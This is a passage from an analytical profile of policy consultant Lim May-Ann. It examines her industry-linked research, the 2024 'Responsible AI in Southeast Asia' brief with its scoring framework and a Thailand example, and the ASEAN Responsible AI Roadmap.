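Its examples of good practice all come from members. They include Cisco's plan to certify 50,000 cybersecurity professionals, which could plausibly help with the shortage of trained staff, and Amazon's US$5 billion investment in cloud infrastructure in Thailand. The coalition calls them "working models that governments can scale". Amazon's investment is mainly a business expansion, and a government would need evidence that it reduced the number or severity of attacks before copying it.

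In October 2025 Lim represented CCAPAC in Hanoi, where governments were signing the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, describes it as the first UN criminal justice convention in over 20 years. According to VOV's *Hanoi Convention*, the treaty covers extradition, legal assistance, the sharing of electronic evidence and the criminalisation of cyberattacks. It therefore addresses the last of the guidebook's six conditions, the gaps between national laws.

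Harmonisation is more contentious here than it was for mobile phones. Common rules on evidence can help police trace a scam across several countries, but they can also help a repressive government obtain data about its critics. *Dispatch from Hanoi* (Anjum, 2025) reported that civil society groups, digital rights advocates and technology companies were concerned about online freedoms. Cloud companies are particularly affected because they hold much of the data investigators want.

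Lim's panel discussed these questions on 26 October. The organiser, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, or GI-TOC (2025), had asked how governments would uphold the treaty's human rights and data protection safeguards. Canada paid for the event. GI-TOC's programme lists seven speakers for the one-hour event, including officials from Canada, Britain, the Philippines and Fiji, with Lim the only speaker from an industry association. It gives the topics, mainly scams, safeguards and regional cooperation, but not the speakers' views.

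### What she means by fairness

Lim gave a more personal view in the Datasphere Initiative's *Lim May-Ann highlights the importance of equity* (2023), published for International Women's Day. Asked why equity should be a core goal of data policy, she said that technology often suffers from "invisible bias" and that "different eyes and different perspectives are needed" to notice it. She compared this bias to the Y2K bug, the date-handling fault that programmers rushed to repair before 2000, because both are better fixed before they do harm.

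The comparison supports acting early, but little else. Programmers knew what the Y2K fault was and when it would occur, whereas people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment in a data system and may not notice it for years. Her remedies were also personal: mentoring young professionals, letting junior analysts try different kinds of work, and training volunteers to build technology for people with disabilities. These could widen the range of people who work in technology, but she did not propose a rule about how companies or governments should use data.

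When Lim spoke of fairness, she was talking about people whom technology overlooks, while Greg Francis, her employer's chief executive, was talking mostly about technology that markets are slow to accept. He wrote in *Fair Tech and Why We Want It* that fairness "cannot be defined out of context", and that every company wants a level playing field and fair terms of trade. For the firm's 25th anniversary, Access Partnership (2024) linked "Fair Tech" to its founding call to harmonise regulation worldwide, and Francis regretted the scepticism that innovators still meet. These concerns can coincide, as when a cheaper service reaches a poor district, but a regulator may also have to choose between them.

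### Can the research be independent?

In the merger announcement, Access Partnership described itself as "dedicated to opening markets for technology", and Francis said that absorbing TRPC would help it "better offer unbiased solutions". The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a government considering a restriction needs advice from someone who hasn't already decided that the market should be open. Francis also cited TRPC's work for ACCA, itself a lobby group, as part of the experience that would make unbiased advice possible.

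Clients can influence research without distorting its findings, by choosing which questions to pay for. They may fund an accurate study of what data localisation costs companies, for example, while nobody funds a study of what it protects. Lim counts among her achievements winning projects and clients that will "raise key issues in thought leadership", so finding clients and choosing research subjects are connected in her job.

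Access Partnership responds that technology policy "must treat all stakeholders fairly", and that the firm works for governments as well as companies. This response has some merit, because a consultancy that gave governments slanted advice would risk losing them as clients, and its corporate clients don't all want the same rules. But most of those companies want easier access to markets, so their disagreements are a poor safeguard against slanted advice on that question.

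Disclosure would let readers judge for themselves, but it varies widely. INTERPOL names the fund behind the guidebook, and CCAPAC lists its members. The Broadband Commission calls Access Partnership a "knowledge partner", a term that does not make clear whether anyone paid for the writing. The Datasphere Initiative's entry on the Fair Tech Institute does not mention Access Partnership, and it refers readers to the institute's website for its funders instead of naming them. The merger announcement praised TRPC as "a discreet shaper of policy for 25 years", though discretion is an odd quality to praise in a source of public research.

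The new institute's promise of editorial independence is the strongest of these, but its page names no grants and doesn't explain how commissioned work fits the promise. The institute also starts from favourable conclusions, such as that AI "will advance humanity by serving as a cognitive multiplier", while an independent think tank might ask whether it will. Even an institute with corporate money can disclose more. ADB's *Tech for Good Institute*, a profile of another Southeast Asian policy body, names the ride-hailing and delivery company Grab as that body's seed funder. Lim's institute could likewise state the source of the money in each report.

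## How did her work reach AI governance, and what does it recommend?

Lim came to AI through her work on data policy. AI systems learn from large amounts of data, so the data rules she had worked on for a decade also affect what companies can build with AI. Her best-documented work on AI is a joint report, *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (Gonzalez, Kaul, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which examined how well 11 economies were placed to use AI fairly and safely. Lim is one of six authors, all from Access Partnership. The acknowledgements don't say who wrote which part, so the conclusions should be credited to the whole team.

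AI became prominent in Lim's own biographies only later. Her International Institute of Communications profile, from her time as director of data governance, did not list AI among her subjects. By December 2025, she had earned her AI governance certificate, and her CV listed AI first among emerging technologies.

### How the team worked and what it found

The brief came out of an 18-month project involving Access Partnership, the ASEAN Secretariat, the US government's aid agency USAID, and DAI, a development contractor. Five people at USAID and two at DAI guided the authors. Between March and November 2023, Access Partnership consulted more than 170 AI practitioners from companies, governments, universities and non-profits, and combined what they said with published research. The brief names USAID as a partner, while Access Partnership's project page, *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (2023),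 mentions only "an international development agency".

The firm's ties to technology companies are less of a worry here than in its work for industry, because it was working with a public agency. The team was willing to criticise those companies, reporting complaints that big technology firms were "hoarding" skilled workers and investment, which left local start-ups short of both. It still advised governments to work with the same firms to get tools, data and expertise.

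Six of the 11 economies had a national AI strategy: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste did not. But a strategy often changed little. Ministries had overlapping or contradictory plans, and AI agencies had unclear mandates. The experts consulted also warned that an agency can't carry out anything without authority and a budget.

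Governments and business leaders also ranked responsible AI below attracting investment. They mostly saw AI as a way to cut costs and bring in venture capital, which was scarce outside Singapore (US$1.9 billion in 2022) and Indonesia (US$529 million). Many thought responsible AI was too new or too abstract to produce measurable results.

The team argued that responsible AI would bring economic gains. It took a forecast by the consultancy Kearney that AI could add up to US$950 billion to the region's economies by 2030, and estimated that responsible AI would add at least US$230 billion more. This is the weakest number in the brief, because it assumes that avoiding AI's harms would add at least 20% to AI's economic potential, and the only source given for that is the team's own consultations. Twenty percent of US$950 billion is US$190 billion, so the calculation must include a step that the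 brief leaves out. The brief fairly describes the estimate as a first attempt, and a finance ministry shouldn't base its plans on it.

### The benchmarking framework

The second half of the brief is a method for governments to measure their own progress. It has 40 criteria, each a question such as "is there a national AI body?", in four groups that the team calls pillars:

- national AI laws, strategies and agencies (6 criteria)
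- principles, guidelines and standards for responsible AI (10)
- skills, infrastructure, and use of AI by government and business (9)
- safeguards against harm, and the outside groups that press for them (15)

A "yes" usually earns three points and a "no" earns none. A country gets 1.5 points for a half-answer, which can mean that the government has announced a measure but not adopted it, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The highest possible total is 120, and the team converts it to a scale of 100:

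score = 100 × (points ÷ 120)

The score places a country at one of three levels, each with its own advice.

| Level | Score | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0–35 | Write a national AI strategy, put one body in charge, fund both, teach AI skills, improve internet access |
| Promising | 36–70 | Make responsible AI central to policy, coordinate ministries, train people for the jobs employers need to fill |
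| Advanced | 71–100 | Involve marginalised groups in designing AI, share knowledge with neighbours, update policy often, keep retraining workers and officials |

Several of the method's criteria cover whether a strategy has clear milestones or whether an agency has a budget, so a government can't score well just by publishing a document. Others cover indigenous communities and minorities. The team had found that none of the national strategies contained the words "indigenous" or "minority".

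The scoring is less careful than the questions. The team says it gave the pillars no weights, to avoid oversimplifying, but pillars with more questions count for more when the points are added up. Safeguards against harm make up 37.5% of the score, while laws, strategies and agencies make up 15%. That may be a sensible balance for a measure of responsible AI, but the team doesn't justify it in the brief.

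The half-points cause a bigger problem. On 32 of the 40 criteria, inconclusive evidence earns 1.5 points. A country with inconclusive evidence on all 32, and nothing on the other eight, would score 40 and count as "promising". A badly documented country could therefore miss the advice for emerging economies, which may be what it needs.

The framework also deducts points from countries whose data or privacy laws "directly contradict" efforts to promote AI. The brief's example is Indonesia's restrictions on storing data abroad. Lim's industry had long argued against such restrictions, and ACCA's Cloud Readiness Index had marked countries down for similar rules. A separate criterion that rewards privacy protection partly offsets the deduction.

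Unlike the index, the framework isn't meant to rank countries, and the team did not expect to publish the scores. This avoids embarrassing governments over tiny differences. It also means outsiders can't check the results, and a government with a low score faces little pressure to improve.

### Thailand as an example

The brief's profile of Thailand gives no score or level, but it contains enough facts to show how the method would work. The points below come from applying the team's rules to those facts and are not official ratings.

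| Criterion | What the brief reports | Points |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | In place since July 2022 | 3 |
| National coordinating body | A working committee for the strategy | 3 |
| International agreement on AI ethics | Adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation | 3 |
| Responsible AI measures in the strategy | Plans for an ethics policy and standard | 3 |
| Government use of AI | Chatbots that answer citizens' questions | 3 |
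| Test environment for AI companies | Proposed in a draft law of August 2023 | 1.5 |
| Enough AI workers | A shortage of local talent | 0 |
| No data law that contradicts AI policy | Strict controls on online speech | Unclear |

The first three rows are easy to score, but the UNESCO row is of little use for comparing the 11 economies because they all adopted the recommendation and get the points.

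The last row shows how much a score can depend on the assessor. The brief describes Thailand's support for AI as "in contradiction with" its laws on online content, including the ban on insulting the monarchy. But the criterion covers only data governance and privacy laws. An assessor who reads it strictly would give Thailand three points, while one who follows the spirit of the brief would give none.

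The evidence can also be inconsistent. In one passage the team groups Thailand with countries that recognise AI's harms but offer no guidance on dealing with them. Elsewhere it lists Thai AI ethics guidelines from 2019, and according to the profile, the cabinet approved an ethics guideline in February 2021. Several criteria cover such guidelines, so this could change Thailand's score by several points.

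Eight criteria out of 40 are too few to place Thailand at any level, but they suggest that the framework works better as a checklist than as a measurement. Even without a total score, a Thai official could learn from it that the country needs more AI specialists and an actual test environment.

### Should Southeast Asia have one rule?

The team argued that a single approach would not suit the whole region, mainly because of the gap between countries. In a 2022 index of government readiness for AI, which the brief reproduces, Singapore scored 84.1 out of 100 and Timor-Leste 30.9. Timor-Leste has since joined ASEAN. According to Fulcrum's *What is shaping artificial intelligence (AI) governance policies in Southeast Asia*, only 34% of the country's people used the internet in 2023, and its main digital plan doesn't explicitly mention AI. Rules written for Singapore's banks and hospitals would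 be of little use there. The experts consulted for the brief added that rules imposed from above seldom work in the region.

The team therefore preferred shared principles that each government applies at its own pace. ASEAN had just adopted this approach in its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in February 2024. The Guide, which is voluntary, sets out seven principles:

- transparency and explainability
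- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

The Guide also includes a template for organisations to assess an AI system's risks, and proposes an ASEAN working group on AI governance. The brief supports all of this, but notes that neither the Guide nor the national strategies mention minorities or indigenous people.

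This is a looser kind of harmonisation than Lim had called for in her commentaries on mobile phones and data. The team warned in the brief that because ASEAN's initiatives aren't binding, countries may end up with gaps, overlaps and incompatible rules. The team hoped that international technical standards would help. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company could follow one such standard in all 11 countries. But companies can usually choose whether to adopt a standard, and the team acknowledged that regulators or dominant firms could impose standards that shut out newcomers.

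The differences between countries are a good argument against a single regional law, but not against binding national laws, which can be as strict or as simple as each country can manage. Thailand had already published a draft decree in October 2022 that put heavier duties on riskier AI systems. Vietnam has gone further with an AI law that took effect on 1 March 2026.

Few readers of the brief would have expected this of Vietnam. The team had searched the six national strategies for words such as "fair", "ethical" and "trustworthy", and Vietnam's did worst, matching only one of six groups of words. The team had cautioned that the search was only illustrative, and Vietnam's law bears this out, since the wording of its strategy was a poor guide to whether the government would regulate.

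The brief's own findings support the case for binding law. Voluntary guidance works best when companies and officials already want to follow it, but the team found that both put investment first. Guidance also can't settle who pays when AI injures someone, because only a legislature or a court can supply a clear procedure for liability. The brief notes that no such procedure exists for a surgical robot that malfunctions or a self-driving car that crashes.

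Some harms also cross borders, so one country's law may not be enough. A scam that uses AI-generated voices, for instance, can target people in one country from another. In *Malaysia’s role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, Yeoh and Tan describe a worldwide shift in 2025 from AI safety towards faster development, and argue that the region needs to cooperate on risks that no member country can contain alone.

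However, a law needs someone to enforce it. The team concluded that governments in the region find it harder to carry out AI policies than to design them, and an agency without staff or money will struggle to police companies just as it struggles to promote guidelines. When the brief was written, Cambodia was still developing its personal data rules, which an AI law would normally build on. Binding rules therefore make most sense in countries with working regulators, while voluntary guidance is a reasonable start for the others. Vietnam's law should provide better evidence once regulators have had time to enforce it.

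### From the brief to the ASEAN Roadmap

The brief was always meant to lead to a plan of action, which became the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025–2030). ASEAN says the Roadmap builds on the brief's regional survey and benchmarking framework. USAID paid for the Roadmap, DAI is responsible for its contents, and the tables credit Access Partnership. The opening pages name no individual authors, so they don't show how much Lim contributed.

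The Roadmap has two tracks. The regional track contains 15 actions for ASEAN and its committees, on skills, inclusion, governance and cooperation. The national track contains 23 actions for individual governments, sorted by the brief's three levels:

- Emerging countries should write an AI strategy, choose a body to coordinate it, and build basic digital skills.
- Promising countries should give that body real power, strengthen data protection, and set up a test environment for AI companies.
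- Advanced countries should revise their rules as AI changes, write provisions for at-risk groups, and develop technologies that protect privacy.

The national track corrects a weakness in the brief's advice for each level. In its general recommendations, the team had urged every government in the region to prioritise responsible AI and assess AI's risks. But its list for emerging economies was mostly about strategy, skills and infrastructure, and responsible AI had its own heading only in the list for promising economies. An emerging economy that followed only its own list could spread AI widely before it had many protections. Under the Roadmap, emerging countries should also enforce privacy rules and set up ways to monitor and reduce AI risks.

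After workshops with people from the region, ASEAN chose eight of the actions as priorities, all from the regional track. They include training officials, supporting start-ups, extending internet infrastructure and holding more discussions on governance. Governments can easily agree on these actions, and none would stop a company from releasing a harmful product.

Another priority is to build secure platforms for sharing data, so that AI systems in different places can work together. This resembles Lim's 2014 proposal that ASEAN make it easier for companies and particular industries to share data across borders. The resemblance is weak evidence of her influence, because data sharing was common in AI plans by the 2020s.

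The Roadmap soon lost its funder when the United States closed USAID in 2025. USAID had paid for writing the plan, so its closure doesn't prevent ASEAN from carrying the plan out. But poorer members have lost one possible source of help.

Regional alignment was still a goal in June 2026, well into the Roadmap's second year. The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) reported that Singapore planned to use its coming turn as ASEAN chair to align members' approaches to AI governance and make it easier to move data between countries. ASEAN also expected to sign its Digital Economy Framework Agreement in November 2026. The Roadmap is meant to bring countries' AI policies into line with that agreement.

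### Which risks do the brief and Lim discuss?

The brief mostly covers harms that were already visible in 2023. Its examples of bias include a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it disadvantaged women, and a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that raised fears of discrimination against people in poor neighbourhoods. It also discusses surveillance, deepfakes, scams, job losses, data breaches and AI's energy use. Two criteria concern human control. The first is whether a country has guidelines on human oversight of AI, and the second is whether it has guidelines for AI that assists in life-and-death decisions, such as those involving autonomous weapons.

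The team also saw a risk in AI that ignores most of the region's people. Developers train most systems on Western, English-language data, so the systems may serve rural and minority communities badly or overlook them. Lim had described a similar "invisible bias" in her 2023 interview on equity, but several of the people consulted raised the same concern, so there is no reason to credit the team's point to her.

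The brief's main chapters do not discuss alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the possibility that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. They mention Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, where such dangers were a main topic, only as a source of geopolitical tension. The omission probably reflects the brief's task, which was to help governments at very different stages build basic institutions. It is not reliable evidence of what the six authors think of those dangers.

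Lim's CV adds little about her own views. She lists "risk assessments around emerging tech" as an area of expertise, with AI as an example, and says her work for ACCA included educating officials, journalists and academics about AI and machine learning. She doesn't say there which risks worry her most, or whether she would prefer binding law to voluntary guidance. Her name on the brief shows she was willing to put forward its recommendations, but the brief had six authors and a government partner, so she may not have chosen the same ones herself.
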